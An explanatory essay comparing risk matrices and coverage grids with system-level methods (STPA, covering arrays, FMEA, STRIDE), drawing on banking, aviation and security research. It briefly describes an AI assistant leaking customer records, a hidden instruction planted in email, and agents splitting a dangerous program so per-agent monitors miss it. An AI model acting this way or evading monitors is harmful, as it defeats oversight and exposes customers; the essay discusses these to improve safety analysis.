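Talbot also questions the evidence for "centring bias", a tendency to avoid the ends of a scale. One analysis of information technology projects found that 75 per cent of the scores were 3 or 4. Critics treat this as a bias in the raters, but Talbot thinks most risks worth recording are moderate, because an organisation that faced likely catastrophes would not last long and nobody records trivial risks such as paper cuts. This is plausible, but we can't tell from the scores alone which explanation is right.

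Talbot also makes a weaker argument, that poor resolution matters less than it seems because dealing well with the ten highest risks usually takes care of the next 20 too. But a matrix that reverses rankings could put the wrong risks in the top ten. He points to the many successful organisations that use matrices, but admits that he found no evidence linking matrix use to how long an organisation survives.

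The most common defence is that a matrix gets people talking. Talbot (2018) wrote that the discussion is sometimes more useful than the rating itself. According to Oil IT Journal's *Fatal flaws in risk matrix*, practitioners told Bratvold after he presented the oil industry review that matrices were good communication tools despite their flaws. He replied that using them meant "having the wrong conversation". Both could be right, because workshop participants might uncover a danger that nobody had mentioned and then spend an hour arguing about whether to rate it 3 or 4.

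Vatanpour and colleagues tested Cox's warning on real data about infections from blood transfusions in Canada. They placed 12 infections in a matrix based on criteria from the UK's National Health Service, using recorded frequencies and their own estimates of severity. Frequency and severity had a strong negative correlation (−0.81), which should have made reversals likely. Range compression was severe, since the largest risk in the low category was a thousand times the smallest. But there were no reversals between categories, as every infection in the medium category was a larger risk than every infection in the low one.

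The team had to add four invented infections, based on a curve fitted to the data, to produce a reversal. Two of these were rated medium even though the curve gave them a smaller risk than a real infection rated low. The team concluded that the problem is real but limited in practice, and that people should use a matrix to inform a decision but not to settle it. Twelve infections are too few to show that reversals are rare in general, especially since none was rated high.

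Krisper goes further, listing 24 problems with matrices and proposing to replace them with numerical estimates that include a range of uncertainty. This avoids the artificial boundaries, but someone has to put a defensible range on each risk. Vatanpour and colleagues say they have no viable alternative to offer when people know little about how often a harm occurs or how bad it would be, as is the case with many newer AI risks.

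### What better labels can fix

Some of the trouble may come from how people read a matrix. The UK's National Risk Register, a government list of possible emergencies, has used a matrix with likelihood labelled from 1 to 5, even though each step up means an event is five times as likely. Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues (2021), in *How People Understand Risk Matrices*, used two online experiments to test whether a different design would help. The participants were a sample of the general public that matched the UK population by age and sex.

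In the first experiment, 1,426 people read about imaginary flood risks in one of four formats: a standard matrix, a matrix with square cells, a matrix whose cells got larger towards the top right, or a short paragraph. They then answered 18 questions comparing risks, such as which of two had fallen more. Average scores ranged from 7.2 to 7.75. People who saw the matrix with growing cells scored slightly higher than those who read the paragraph, while scores for the other two matrices did not differ significantly from the paragraph group's.

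The second experiment had 1,273 new participants and tested different labels. Half the groups saw the usual 1 to 5, and the other half saw 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625. Everyone was told that each step meant a fivefold increase. The average score was 7.6 out of 18 with the usual labels and 10.4 with the new ones. Part of the gain came from questions that people could answer by reading a number off the axis, but most of it remained when Sutherland and colleagues left those questions out.

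This is a large improvement for such a small change, although people with the better labels still got over 40% of the questions wrong. Whichever design they saw, participants slightly preferred reducing the impact of a flood to reducing its likelihood. Each matrix showed only one or two risks, and most participants had little or no experience with matrices, so the results may not apply to professionals working with a full one.

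The experiment also could not test whether people put risks in the right cells, because the researchers had already placed them. Clearer labels help a reader understand that a 4 is much worse than a 3, but not that a risk rated 4 should have been a 3. They also don't stop a hazard just below a boundary from getting a lower rating than a smaller hazard just above it.

### What carries over to coverage grids

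Cox's reversal requires two ordered scales and a true risk that depends on both, and most coverage grids have neither. Privacy is not a higher or lower value than fraud, nor is deployment a higher value than data collection, so someone could swap two rows without changing what the grid means. Such grids have no curves of equal risk for the cells to cut across, so Cox's theorem does not apply to them and does not prove that they are worse than useless.

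The problem of coarse categories does carry over, because it comes from the rating scale used within each cell. In the map of AI governance documents, a single paragraph of clear measures and a long technical standard can both count as "good coverage". Ambiguity carries over too, as the language model's trouble with "governance failure" showed, and there is no reason to think human raters would always agree.

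A coverage grid can also rank two policies in the wrong order if its ratings reflect detail rather than effectiveness, as they do in the governance map. A long list of weak measures can then get a better rating than a short rule that solves the problem. How often this happens depends on how closely detail correlates with effectiveness, which can't be determined from the table's structure alone.

### When two products cover the same cell

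The best measurements of what a filled cell means come from computer security. The MITRE Corporation, a US non-profit, maintains a catalogue called ATT&CK of the methods that real attackers have used. The 2022 version groups its 191 techniques, such as stealing passwords or deleting logs, under 14 goals. Companies buy software that watches their computers for signs of these techniques. The software works mainly through rules. Each rule raises an alert when it finds a particular kind of activity, and the vendor labels the rule with the technique it is meant to catch. A table with techniques as rows and products as columns is a coverage grid, and a cell is filled if the product has at least one rule labelled with that technique.

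Virkud, Inam and colleagues (2024), in *How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?*, compared the rules of three commercial products. Carbon Black covered 55 per cent of the techniques, Splunk 52 per cent and Elastic 48 per cent. These figures count every rule equally, including those that the vendors themselves consider low-risk and that analysts are unlikely to look at first. With only the high-risk rules, Splunk's coverage fell to 25 per cent and Elastic's to 26 per cent. (Carbon Black does not publish risk scores.)

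Full cells can also represent very different amounts of protection. Carbon Black has 142 rules for one technique, in which attackers use trusted system programs to run their own code, and a single rule for some others. A table of ticks would mark all of these techniques the same way.

More rules would not make two products equivalent, because rules with the same label can detect different things. One of the 191 techniques is sending stolen data out through an unusual channel. Elastic has a rule with this label that flags email traffic on a non-standard port, while Splunk's flags certain uses of a tool for finding internet addresses. Either rule would fill the cell, but an attack that triggers one may not trigger the other. Each vendor may have further rules for the technique, and a buyer could find out only by reading the vendors' rules.

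Conversely, almost identical protections can fill different cells. Elastic's rule for the address tool is nearly the same as Splunk's, but Elastic files it under ways attackers communicate with a computer they control.

Virkud and colleagues examined how common such disagreements are by finding 37 specific threats, such as a piece of malware or a criminal group, that are named in the rules of at least two products. For 19 of the 37, no two products shared a technique label. Only one threat had identical labels across products. For the attacker group FIN7, the three products used 14 different labels in total and had none in common.

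This makes two ticks in the same row poor evidence of the same protection. It doesn't mean that 19 of the threats would get past one of the products, because a general rule can stop an attack without naming it. A criminal group may also use many techniques, so two vendors can both be right while describing different parts of its behaviour. The same caution applies to comparing AI models that each have a tick for "cyberattack" after different tests.

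The study also gives a reason not to fill every cell. Fifty-three of the techniques had no rule in any of the three products. Virkud and colleagues judged that 21 of these could not be detected effectively, often because a rule would raise too many false alarms. Others took place on social media or other systems that the software can't monitor. A vendor could still write rules for some of them and advertise higher coverage, but its customers would have more false alarms to sort through.

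## The case that risks arise between cells

Better ratings would solve many of these problems, but they would not have prevented the company's assistant from leaking data. Every entry in the company's grid was already correct, and the leak happened only because the assistant had both record access and email. Researchers in system safety, a branch of engineering, argue that checking each part separately cannot rule out accidents like this, even when every check is correct.

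### Perrow on complexity and coupling

The sociologist Charles Perrow made the best-known version of this argument in *Normal Accidents* (1984). He thought two features together make a system prone to serious accidents. One is interactive complexity, which means parts affect each other in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot easily see. The other is tight coupling, which means trouble in one part quickly reaches others, with little slack or time to step in.

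If the assistant's emails waited overnight for staff to read them, the leak would be just as unexpected, but someone would have a chance to stop it. If the emails go out within seconds, the company may first hear about the leak from a customer. Tight coupling is easier to manage in a simple system, because trouble spreads along a path that designers can foresee and block.

The rows and columns of a coverage grid list risks and stages, but they normally don't show which parts affect which others, or how fast.

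Perrow called these accidents "normal" because the system as built allows them, even if they are rare. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) write in their account of his work that designers who had foreseen the behaviour would probably have changed the design. So the better a team deals with the dangers it has thought of, the more of the remaining danger comes from things with no row in the grid.

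Perrow also criticised organisations for multiplying the small failure probabilities of separate components and then ignoring the tiny result. The multiplication is correct only if the failures are independent. If two safeguards each fail on one day in a thousand, independent failures would coincide about once every 2,700 years. But if both safeguards need the same power supply, and it fails on one day in ten thousand, they will fail together about once every 27 years. A grid could contain an accurate, good rating for each safeguard and still omit the power supply.

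### Leveson on accidents without failures

The engineer Nancy Leveson argues that an accident can happen when no component has failed. A component is reliable if it does what its specification requires, but safety depends on how components work together and on the people and organisations around them. In the leaking assistant, no part was broken. The record system returned the right records, and the email system sent the message it received.

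Leveson therefore treats safety as a matter of control. Her theory describes a system as a hierarchy of software, managers and regulators, in which some parts direct others and receive feedback from them. An accident happens when the controls let the system enter a hazardous state, and an analyst works backwards from the harm to find out how the controls could allow it. The search procedure STPA builds on this theory. For the assistant, the analyst would ask how customer records could leave the company. The grid's question was whether someone had dealt with privacy at deployment, and it is much easier to answer yes to that.

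Boeing's 737 MAX shows how a good result for a component can mislead when the component is moved to a new system. According to Kroll and colleagues, Boeing told regulators that a new subsystem was safe partly because it had worked well in a military tanker aircraft. The MAX version differed in important ways that Boeing did not communicate to pilots, and a series of fatal accidents followed. The subsystem's good record in the tanker was evidence about a different combination of aircraft, software and crew.

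People who accept that accidents arise from complexity still disagree about what to do. Perrow worried that extra controls add complexity and so create new ways for a system to fail. Leveson answers that a control can help if engineers derive it from an explicit model of the whole system and keep checking it against that model. A redesign that removes the hazard is better still. The company could add a filter that scans the assistant's emails for customer data, but that would add another part that might fail. Taking record access away from any assistant that reads outside email would make the system safer and simpler.

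### Safe models in unsafe systems

Kroll and colleagues apply these ideas to AI. They argue that benchmark scores, alignment training and filters mostly concern the model or other components, whereas harm comes from the model in use. They accept that this work is necessary but deny that it can establish safety by itself. They also argue that using one large model does not leave fewer parts to interact, because what looks like a single part contains a vast number of components, inputs and human decisions.

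One example is a US healthcare model that helped decide which patients should get extra care, using their healthcare costs as a measure of how ill they were. Black patients in the US spend far less than others with equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs, even though its developers had been specifically concerned about bias. The harm required both the use of costs as a measure and the unequal spending.

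Safety measures can also weaken each other. Companies often make a person responsible for catching an AI system's mistakes, but people who only watch a machine tend to become complacent and lose track of what it is doing. A grid with ticks for "accurate model" and "human review" would count two protections, even though the model's accuracy may make the reviewer stop paying attention. *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (Ahmed, Anni and Rony, 2026), a review of research on people who work with AI, describes a similar problem with explanations. Detailed explanations of an AI system's output should help users spot errors, but they can overload busy users, who then accept the output without checking it. Ahmed and colleagues propose a model of how such risks spread from one stage of work to the next, but have not tested it.

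Some disasters have causes other than hidden interactions. Kroll and colleagues describe six lessons that organisations keep failing to learn, and only one is that safe components do not make a safe system. Others concern constant rush and a culture that discourages bad news. Before the Challenger space shuttle exploded in 1986, engineers had repeatedly warned that a launch in cold weather was more likely to fail. The managers failed to act on a danger that an honest entry for that risk would have shown.

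Even their main example of safe parts in an unsafe system is less clear than it looks. They write that investigators of the Chernobyl accident found no specific component failure, but elsewhere they say the Soviet nuclear industry had ignored design flaws. A grid with a row for design flaws might have caught some of the problems.

A grid also has a practical advantage over studying the whole system, because a team can finish it. To study the whole system, someone has to decide where it ends. Kroll and colleagues include training data, software, managers, incentives and political pressures in an "AI system", and they admit that the boundary with its environment is hard to fix.

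### Spera's proof

In the accident examples, people can disagree about what counts as a part or a failure. Spera removes that ambiguity with a small mathematical model, in which a system is a set of capabilities and a list of rules for gaining new ones. In one of the paper's examples, a travel assistant that can book flights and hotels can also issue an itinerary. The "closure" of a set of capabilities is everything a system with those capabilities could eventually do, found by applying the rules until nothing new appears. A set is safe if its closure contains no forbidden capabilities.

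The proof that safety is non-compositional needs only three capabilities, called u1, u2 and f. Only f is forbidden, and the single rule is that u1 and u2 together give f.

- Agent A has only u1. The rule also needs u2, so it does not apply. The closure is {u1}, and A is safe.
- Agent B has only u2. The rule does not apply here either. The closure is {u2}, and B is safe.
- Together, A and B have both u1 and u2. The rule now applies, the closure is {u1, u2, f}, and the pair is unsafe.

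In the customer-service example, u1 is reading customer records, u2 is exchanging email with outsiders, and f is sending the records to an outsider.

Two safe agents can form an unsafe pair only if some rule needs more than one capability. If every rule needed only one, each new ability could be traced back to a single capability that either A or B had at the start, and that agent could have reached the new ability alone. Checking agents separately is therefore enough when no danger has more than one necessary ingredient, which is a useful test of whether a grid suits a particular risk.

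In this model, testing the whole system also covers its parts, because removing a capability never lets a system do more. Every capability in the model can only add to what a system does, so the model can't represent filters or monitors well. In a real system, switching off a filter can let the system do more, so a team that does this after testing the complete system needs to test it again.

To find out how common such rules are, Spera also looked at 900 recorded tasks, from two public collections, in which AI agents used several tools. In 42.6 per cent of the tasks, at least one step needed two or more capabilities together. These were mostly ordinary dependencies, like needing both bookings before issuing an itinerary. The figure suggests that rules involving several capabilities are common, but it does not measure how often accidents happen.

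### Why a stricter test of each agent is not enough

Franco and Gershenson (2026) prove in *Pandora's Toolbox or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* that examining each agent more thoroughly than the original tests did, however thorough the examination, can't in general reveal which agents are safe to combine. Their argument needs only four agents.

Sender 1 sends the number 1 and stops, and Sender 2 sends the number 2 and stops. Receiver 1 runs a dangerous program if it gets a 1, and otherwise stops. Receiver 2 does the same if it gets a 2. Every agent is harmless alone, because the senders never run anything and a receiver on its own never gets a message. Sender 1 is also harmless with Receiver 2, but it is dangerous with Receiver 1.

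Suppose a regulator wants a list of approved agents such that a pair is safe exactly when both members are on the list. Sender 1 and Receiver 2 are safe together, so both must be on the list. Sender 2 and Receiver 1 are also safe together, so both of them must be on it. But then the list contains Sender 1 and Receiver 1, which are dangerous together. No such list is possible, even if the regulator knows everything about each agent.

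A cautious regulator could approve the two senders and reject both receivers. This would rule out every dangerous pair, but also the harmless pair of Sender 1 and Receiver 2. Approving agents one by one can therefore be safe if people are willing to give up some useful combinations, which may be reasonable when the danger is severe.

Monitoring has a similar limit. Franco and Gershenson show that two agents can each run a harmless-looking part of a dangerous program, so that a separate monitor on each agent detects nothing forbidden. A monitor that covered both agents would have a better chance of detecting the program, but the agents may belong to different companies that are unwilling to share the information it would need.

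### When adding up the risks is not cautious

A more modest defence of separate checks is that they give a cautious total. If a team measures each risk at its worst and adds the results, the sum should overstate the combined risk, because the worst cases will rarely all happen together. Banks and their regulators relied on this argument for years.

The international Basel II rules required banks to hold capital, a reserve against losses, for two main kinds of financial risk. Market risk is the danger that prices, interest rates or exchange rates will move against the bank. Credit risk is the danger that borrowers will not repay. Banks calculated the capital for each risk separately and added the two amounts, and many people considered the total conservative. Breuer, Jandačka and colleagues (2008), in *Regulatory capital for market and credit risk interaction*, proved that the total is guaranteed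 to be conservative only if a bank can split its investments into one group that depends only on market conditions and another that depends only on borrowers.

Foreign-currency loans do not split this way. Many households in Austria and in central and eastern Europe took out mortgages in Swiss francs because they had lower interest rates. A borrower who earns euros and owes francs owes more in euros when the euro falls against the franc. Suppose such a borrower owes francs worth €10,000 and can repay up to €12,000. The table shows the bank's loss if the euro falls, if the borrower's income falls, or if both happen.

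| | Income holds: can repay €12,000 | Income falls: can repay €10,500 |
|---|---|---|
| Euro holds: debt is €10,000 | €0 | €0 |
| Euro falls: debt is €11,500 | €0 | €1,000 |

This is the same pattern as in the leaking assistant. Either change alone costs the bank nothing, so the interaction is 1,000 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1,000, the entire loss. Breuer and colleagues apply the same formula to the value of the loans to measure the error from treating the two risks separately.

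The separate calculations miss these losses because each holds the other risk fixed. The market calculation assumes that every borrower repays, so a fall in the euro affects only the bank's profit margin. The credit calculation fixes the exchange rate at its expected value, so it includes defaults caused by personal misfortunes such as losing a job, but not defaults caused by a fall in the euro.

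To find out how much this matters, Breuer and colleagues simulated 100 one-year Swiss franc loans, each worth €10,000, to borrowers who could initially afford to repay €12,000. They generated 100,000 possible economic outcomes from a statistical model of Austria, Switzerland and their main trading partners. They calculated the capital a bank needs as the gap between its expected profit and its average result in the worst cases. These are the results for borrowers with a B+ credit rating, who had a 2 per cent chance of default.

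| Worst cases included | Market risk alone | Credit risk alone | Sum | Both risks together | Together ÷ sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst 10% | €1,102 | €795 | €1,897 | €2,711 | 1.43 |
| Worst 1% | €1,641 | €1,523 | €3,164 | €11,201 | 3.54 |
| Worst 0.1% | €2,032 | €2,257 | €4,289 | €32,568 | 7.59 |

The sum is always too low, and the error grows as the cases become rarer and more severe. A bank that held only enough to cover the sum would have less than a third of what it needed in the worst 1 per cent of cases.

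Safer borrowers give an even more striking result. For those with a rating of BBB+, who had only a 0.1 per cent chance of default, credit risk alone required €3 of capital in the worst 0.1 per cent of cases. Market risk alone required €1,951, but the two together required €16,076, or 8.22 times the sum. A grid could correctly rate credit risk for these loans as almost zero. (The estimates for the rarest cases are rough, because they depend on only about a hundred of the simulated outcomes.)

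These are simulated losses on an invented portfolio, and the size of the error depends heavily on how much borrowers can afford to repay. For B+ borrowers in the worst 1 per cent of cases, the ratio falls from 3.54 to 1.83 if they could initially repay €13,000, and rises to 19.51 if they could repay only €11,000. The error also appears with ordinary loans in euros, because higher interest rates can push borrowers into default, but it is smaller, with ratios between 1.25 and 2.75.

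Adding the risks can also give a total that is too high. *Towards the integrated measurement and management of market and credit risk* (Hartmann, Kwast and Praet, 2009) describes a study of UK data in which this happened. When interest rates rise, more borrowers default and banks' margins shrink, but over time banks can charge higher rates on their loans and recover some of the loss. The sum leaves out that recovery. The paper summarises a research project for the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for banks, and concludes that the sum can be too high or too low, depending on the case. The Committee's working paper, *Findings on the interaction of market and credit risk* (2009), adds that the financial crisis illustrated how market and credit risk can reinforce each other.

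So a total built from separate checks may be too high or too low, and we can't tell which from the separate results. Breuer and colleagues suggest a way to keep the two calculations and still be cautious. The market calculation could assume that all borrowers can afford very little, so that many of them default when the euro falls. If the assumed amount is low enough, the total becomes an overestimate. The equivalent for the customer-service assistant would be to run the privacy test with email switched on. Both methods work only if someone already knows which other condition to make worse.

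### A row for interactions

Defenders of grids can reply that the simple fix is to add a row called "interactions" or "multi-agent risk". The nearly empty row for multi-agent risks was useful because it showed how little US federal documents covered them, and an empty "interactions" row could show a similar gap.

Such a row can also be specific. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) works through two imagined settings, an electricity network and a welfare system, to identify what could go wrong when many AI agents interact. In the electricity market, for example, trading agents might follow each other and make prices unstable, or keep prices high without agreeing to do so. A regulator could run simulations to look for both problems.

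Critics can answer that the row identifies a problem but not which combinations to examine. A "multi-agent risk" row is too narrow to cover the leaking assistant, which is a single agent with two features. An "interactions" row would cover it, but a tick there could mean that a reviewer checked three pairs of cells or all 10,296. The reviewer also can't complete the row by rereading the others, because those describe the system's components, and Darius and colleagues define emergent behaviour as behaviour of the whole system that nobody can deduce from its components.

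Spera's model suggests that a useful row would list every set of capabilities that is unsafe but becomes safe if any one of them is removed. In the model, a group of agents is unsafe exactly when their pooled capabilities include one of these sets. Once "record access and outside email" is on the list, a simple comparison can flag every product that has both.

Making the list is the hard part. Spera's proof starts from a known set of rules, whereas a real safety team has to discover that record access and email are dangerous together. The list can also be extremely long. If a forbidden result needs 20 intermediate steps, and either of two capabilities is enough for each step, then every way of choosing one capability per step is a smallest dangerous combination, and there are 2^20, or more than a million, of them.

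Spera also claims that deciding whether a given combination belongs on the list is computationally hard, but this appears to be a mistake. If the rules are known, a computer can work out the combination's closure, then repeat the calculation with each capability removed in turn, and Spera's own algorithm does each calculation quickly. The hard part is learning the rules and deciding which combinations to suspect.

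Banking regulators eventually named a specific interaction between risks. The European Systemic Risk Board (2011), an EU body that watches for threats to the financial system, recommended that national supervisors make banks hold adequate capital for foreign-currency lending, particularly for the way credit and market risks affect each other. A supervisor can check whether a bank has done this. A general instruction to "consider interactions" would have left each bank to work out for itself that lending in francs was the problem.

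## The case for keeping the grid and adding a search for interactions

Banking regulators could warn banks about foreign-currency loans because people had already worked out that the combination was dangerous. A safety team with a new AI product usually has no such warning. Supporters of a middle position would keep the coverage grid as an index of topics and add a separate procedure for searching for dangerous combinations. Engineers have two well-developed procedures for this. One is the covering array, a small set of tests that tries many combinations at once. The other is STPA (system-theoretic process analysis), which is based on Leveson's theory.

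### Every pair in six tests

Suppose the customer-service assistant has ten features that the company can switch on or off, which makes 2^10, or 1,024, possible set-ups. Testing them all would take a long time, but a leak that needs only two features can appear in any test with both of them on, regardless of how the other eight are set. Ten features form 45 pairs, and every test tries one combination of settings for each pair.

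A covering array for pairs is a set of tests in which every combination of values of any two factors appears at least once. For two on-off features, the combinations are both on, both off, and either one on without the other. Six tests are enough to cover every pair among ten such features.

| Feature | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Test 4 | Test 5 | Test 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer records | off | on | on | on | off | off |
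| Outside email | off | on | on | off | on | off |
| Web search | off | on | on | off | off | on |
| File uploads | off | on | off | on | on | off |
| Calendar | off | on | off | on | off | on |
| Refunds | off | on | off | off | on | on |
| Voice calls | off | off | on | on | on | off |
| Translation | off | off | on | on | off | on |
| Running code | off | off | on | off | on | on |
| Memory of past conversations | off | off | off | on | on | on |

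In this table, every feature is off in test 1. Each feature is on in three of the other five tests, and no two features have the same three. There are exactly ten ways to choose three tests from five, one for each feature.

Any two features are both off in test 1. Each is on in three of the other five tests, so they must both be on in at least one of them. No two features are on in the same three tests, so each is also on in some test where the other is off. Customer records and outside email, for example, are both on in tests 2 and 3, so the leak that the company's separate tests missed could appear in either.

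Testing every pair of factors is not always enough. An attacker might send an email with a hidden instruction that the assistant remembers and acts on in a later conversation. That attack needs records, email and memory, and none of the six tests has all three on. *Combinatorial Software Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues, 2009) gives a set of 13 tests that covers every combination of settings for any three of ten on-off factors. There are 120 ways to choose three factors and eight ways to set each trio, so the 13 tests cover 960 combinations.

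The savings are larger for bigger systems. Kuhn and colleagues describe a factory system with 20 controls, each with ten settings, where 180 tests cover every pair of settings out of 10^20 possible set-ups. According to NIST, the US standards institute where Kuhn and Kacker worked, the number of tests grows roughly in proportion to v^t × log n, where n is the number of factors, v is the number of values each can take, and t is the size of the combinations. Extra factors therefore add few tests, and NIST has produced test sets for systems with more than 2,000 factors. Extra values add many more tests. For combinations of three, going from two values to ten multiplies v^t by 125, so NIST advises testers to stay below about ten values per factor.

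If the 144 cells of the governance grid were on-off switches, 11 tests would cover every pair. (The method is the same: one test with everything off, then ten tests in which each switch is on in a different set of six.)

Kuhn and colleagues also report a comparison that Justin Hunter, a co-author, ran on ten projects at six companies. In each project, two small teams tested the same software at the same time. One team chose its tests in the usual way, and the other used a tool to generate tests that cover all pairs. On average, the teams with the tool found 2.4 times as many defects per hour and 13 per cent more defects in total. They found every defect the other teams found, and in five projects they found more. The results are impressive, but Hunter heads a company that sells such a tool.

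### Where AI risks do not fit

A tester can turn record access on or off, but grid headings such as "privacy" and "loss of control" each cover many conditions. Someone has to turn these headings into specific factors before a computer can build the array. If that person forgets a factor, the tests may never vary it. For example, a team that writes all its test emails in English won't learn how the assistant behaves in Polish, however many pairs it covers.

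Each factor also needs a short list of values, which is difficult when the input is ordinary language. Testers could sort emails into honest requests, false claims to be a manager and messages with hidden instructions. But the assistant might reject one false claim and believe another worded slightly differently, and both count as the same value in the array.

For ordinary software, NIST tells testers to check their choice of values by measuring how many of the program's branches (points where the code can take different paths) the tests have run. If the tests miss many, the testers should change the values or cover larger combinations. This check is much less useful for a language model, because the model's behaviour depends mostly on billions of learned numbers and very little on branches in its code.

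Finally, testers need to recognise a failure. A leak is fairly easy to detect, since the company can put invented customers in the records and search outgoing email for their names. Manipulation is harder because someone has to judge whether a reply put unfair pressure on a customer. Effects on jobs or on public debate won't appear in a product test.

AI systems can also respond differently to the same input. If the assistant leaks records in one out of ten conversations when both features are on, there is an 81 per cent chance that two tests with both on will miss the leak. The company would need to run each test many times.

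Covering arrays work well for testing combinations of product features, such as tools, permissions and languages, but poorly for testing combinations of broad risk domains. They can be small because most software failures involve only one or two factors, as NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* explains. Even for software, NIST does not guarantee that the tests will find every defect.

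### STPA on the customer-service assistant

STPA doesn't require a list of switches. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) divides it into four steps, which the company could apply to its assistant before building anything.

The analyst starts with the losses people want to avoid, such as the exposure of customers' private information, and then names the hazards, which are states of the whole system that would lead to a loss in the worst circumstances. One hazard here is that the company sends customer records to someone with no right to them. Leveson and Thomas advise analysts to list no more than about seven to ten hazards. They also advise leaving out causes such as "the filter fails", because naming one cause this early makes it easy to overlook others. Reversing each hazard gives a rule, such as that the company must never send customer records to someone with no right to them.

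In step 2, the analyst draws a diagram of who or what controls what. Managers decide which features the assistant has, the security team can suspend it, and the assistant requests records and sends emails. The diagram also shows the feedback each controller gets, such as access logs and complaints. Every controller acts on some picture of the situation, which Leveson and Thomas call a process model, and that picture can be wrong. For example, a manager may believe that the security team has tested the assistant with all its features on when it has not.

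Step 3 is to consider four ways each control action in the diagram could lead to a hazard. The action might not happen when it should, it might happen when it shouldn't, it might come at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or it might stop too soon or go on too long. For the assistant, part of the result could look like this:

| Control action | Does not happen | Happens | Wrong time or order | Wrong duration |
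|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manager gives the assistant access to records | No leak | Assistant can already exchange email with outsiders | Access starts before anyone tests it with email on | Access continues after another manager turns on outside email |
| Assistant sends a reply | No leak | Reply contains records and goes to an outsider | Reply goes out before the identity check finishes | Does not apply |
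| Security team suspends the assistant | Assistant keeps running during a leak | No leak | Team acts after the records have gone | Team restores service before fixing the cause |

In step 4, the analyst works out how each unsafe action could happen. The manager might have granted access after reading two test reports that both showed no leak, without knowing that each test ran with the other feature off. The assistant might have accepted the name at the bottom of an email as proof of identity. The analyst also considers how a safe action could fail to work, for instance if the security team suspends the assistant but queued emails still go out. The analyst uses these explanations to write specific requirements, which might include that the record system must refuse any request from a conversation with an outsider until the customer has logged in.

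### A table with different rows and columns

Step 3 of STPA produces a table, and a coverage grid is also a table, so people who prefer STPA to grids can't object to tables as such. They disagree with the makers of grids mostly about where the rows and columns come from and what goes in the cells.

A bank and a hospital could use the same coverage grid, but the rows of an STPA table come from a diagram of the system being analyzed. The table's columns are the same for every system, but they list ways an action can go wrong instead of stages or policies.

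Leveson and Thomas also require every entry to state the circumstances that make the action unsafe, because an action such as giving the assistant access to records is not dangerous in itself. In the table above, the circumstance is that outside email is on. The analyst has to look for this second condition to complete the cell, whereas a coverage grid would accept "tested, no leak" without one.

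Coverage grids and STPA also treat safeguards differently. An email filter would fill a cell in a grid, but analysts using STPA would still list the unsafe action it is meant to prevent, because the filter might fail or might not suit the situation. Leveson and Thomas describe STPA as a worst-case method. This approach makes false assurance less likely but produces longer lists.

STPA can still miss things because its rows are only as complete as the diagram. Leveson and Thomas write that the diagram does not usually show purely physical relationships, such as how close two components are or how a fire would spread between them. An analyst might therefore overlook that two backup servers are in the same room if neither controls or sends information to the other.

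### FMEA and STPA on the same car system

Leveson and Thomas write that in every comparison with older methods, STPA found all the causes that those methods found, as well as many others, and cost much less. But Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017) write in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* that people who had introduced STPA or helped develop it ran the earlier comparisons with part-by-part methods. Sulaman and colleagues ran their own comparison on a system that warns a driver of a likely collision and brakes if the driver doesn't respond.

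In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), one of the older methods, the analyst divides a system into parts, lists the ways each part could fail, and works out the cause and effect of each failure. In this study, the analyst also scored each failure from 1 to 5 for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, then multiplied the scores to set priorities. Like a coverage grid, FMEA starts from separate parts.

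One researcher had analysed the braking system with STPA. A second then carried out an FMEA using the same documents, without looking at the earlier results. Neither had a time limit, and they estimated afterwards that they had spent about the same amount of time.

STPA found 22 hazards and FMEA found 21. After the researchers matched hazards that described the same problem, 30 different ones remained. Eleven came only from STPA, eight came only from FMEA, and 11 came from both. (A diagram in the paper gives nine for STPA alone. The difference arises because two broad hazards from STPA each match two narrower ones from FMEA.)

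Some of the eight failures that STPA missed were serious. One, a failure to switch from automatic to manual braking, scored 80 out of a possible 125, the highest score of any failure. Another was an attacker impersonating one of the car's sensors. It scored only 15 because the analyst thought it very unlikely, and Sulaman and colleagues use it as an example of how the scores can mislead.

STPA did slightly better on interactions. Going by the percentages in the paper, about five of the 30 hazards involved interactions between components, and STPA found all five while FMEA found three. STPA also gave more detailed causes, especially for late or missing signals. But FMEA still found some interactions, because an analyst who follows a failure through to its effects has to consider other parts of the system.

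Sulaman and colleagues concluded that the two methods gave similar results, but the two lists together were about 40 per cent longer than either one, which seems to support using both. However, each method had only one analyst, so the differences may have come from the analysts, and two analysts who both used FMEA might also have produced different lists.

*A comparison of hazard analysis methods capability for safety requirements generation* compared STPA with functional hazard analysis, another established method, and concluded that STPA was the better choice for systems made up of several interacting, software-heavy systems. The benefit of STPA probably depends on the system being analysed and the method it is compared with.

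### Security threats by element and by interaction

Experiments with many teams can separate the effect of a method from the effect of one analyst. *Two architectural threat analysis techniques compared* (Tuma and Scandariato, 2018) describes such an experiment on STRIDE, Microsoft's method for finding security threats in a design. The name stands for six kinds of threat, including spoofing (pretending to be someone else), tampering and information disclosure. Analysts diagram how data moves through a system, then search the diagram for these threats.

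Analysts can search a system diagram for threats in two ways. Analysis by element considers each part, such as a sensor, separately. Analysis by interaction considers connected parts together, such as a sensor that sends readings to a control box. If failures tend to occur where parts meet, analysis by interaction might find more threats.

In 27 teams, 110 master's students analysed the same home-monitoring system, with each team using a randomly assigned method. Tuma and Scandariato compared each team's report with a list of the real threats in that team's own diagram. Tuma's doctoral thesis, *Efficiency and Automation in Threat Analysis of Software Systems* (2021), includes the experiment and gives these averages.

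| Average per team | By element | By interaction |
|---|---|---|
| Real threats found | 14.3 | 11.6 |
| False threats reported | 14.2 | 15.0 |
| Real threats missed | 8.8 | 11.8 |
| Hours spent | 3.5 | 3.95 |

Teams that worked by element found about 62 per cent of the real threats, compared with about 49 per cent for teams that worked by interaction. This difference was statistically significant, but the teams did not differ significantly in speed or in the share of their reported threats that were real. Teams that worked by interaction may have found fewer threats because their method is more complicated. Its reference table links kinds of interaction to kinds of threat in 72 places, whereas the table for elements has 20 such links.

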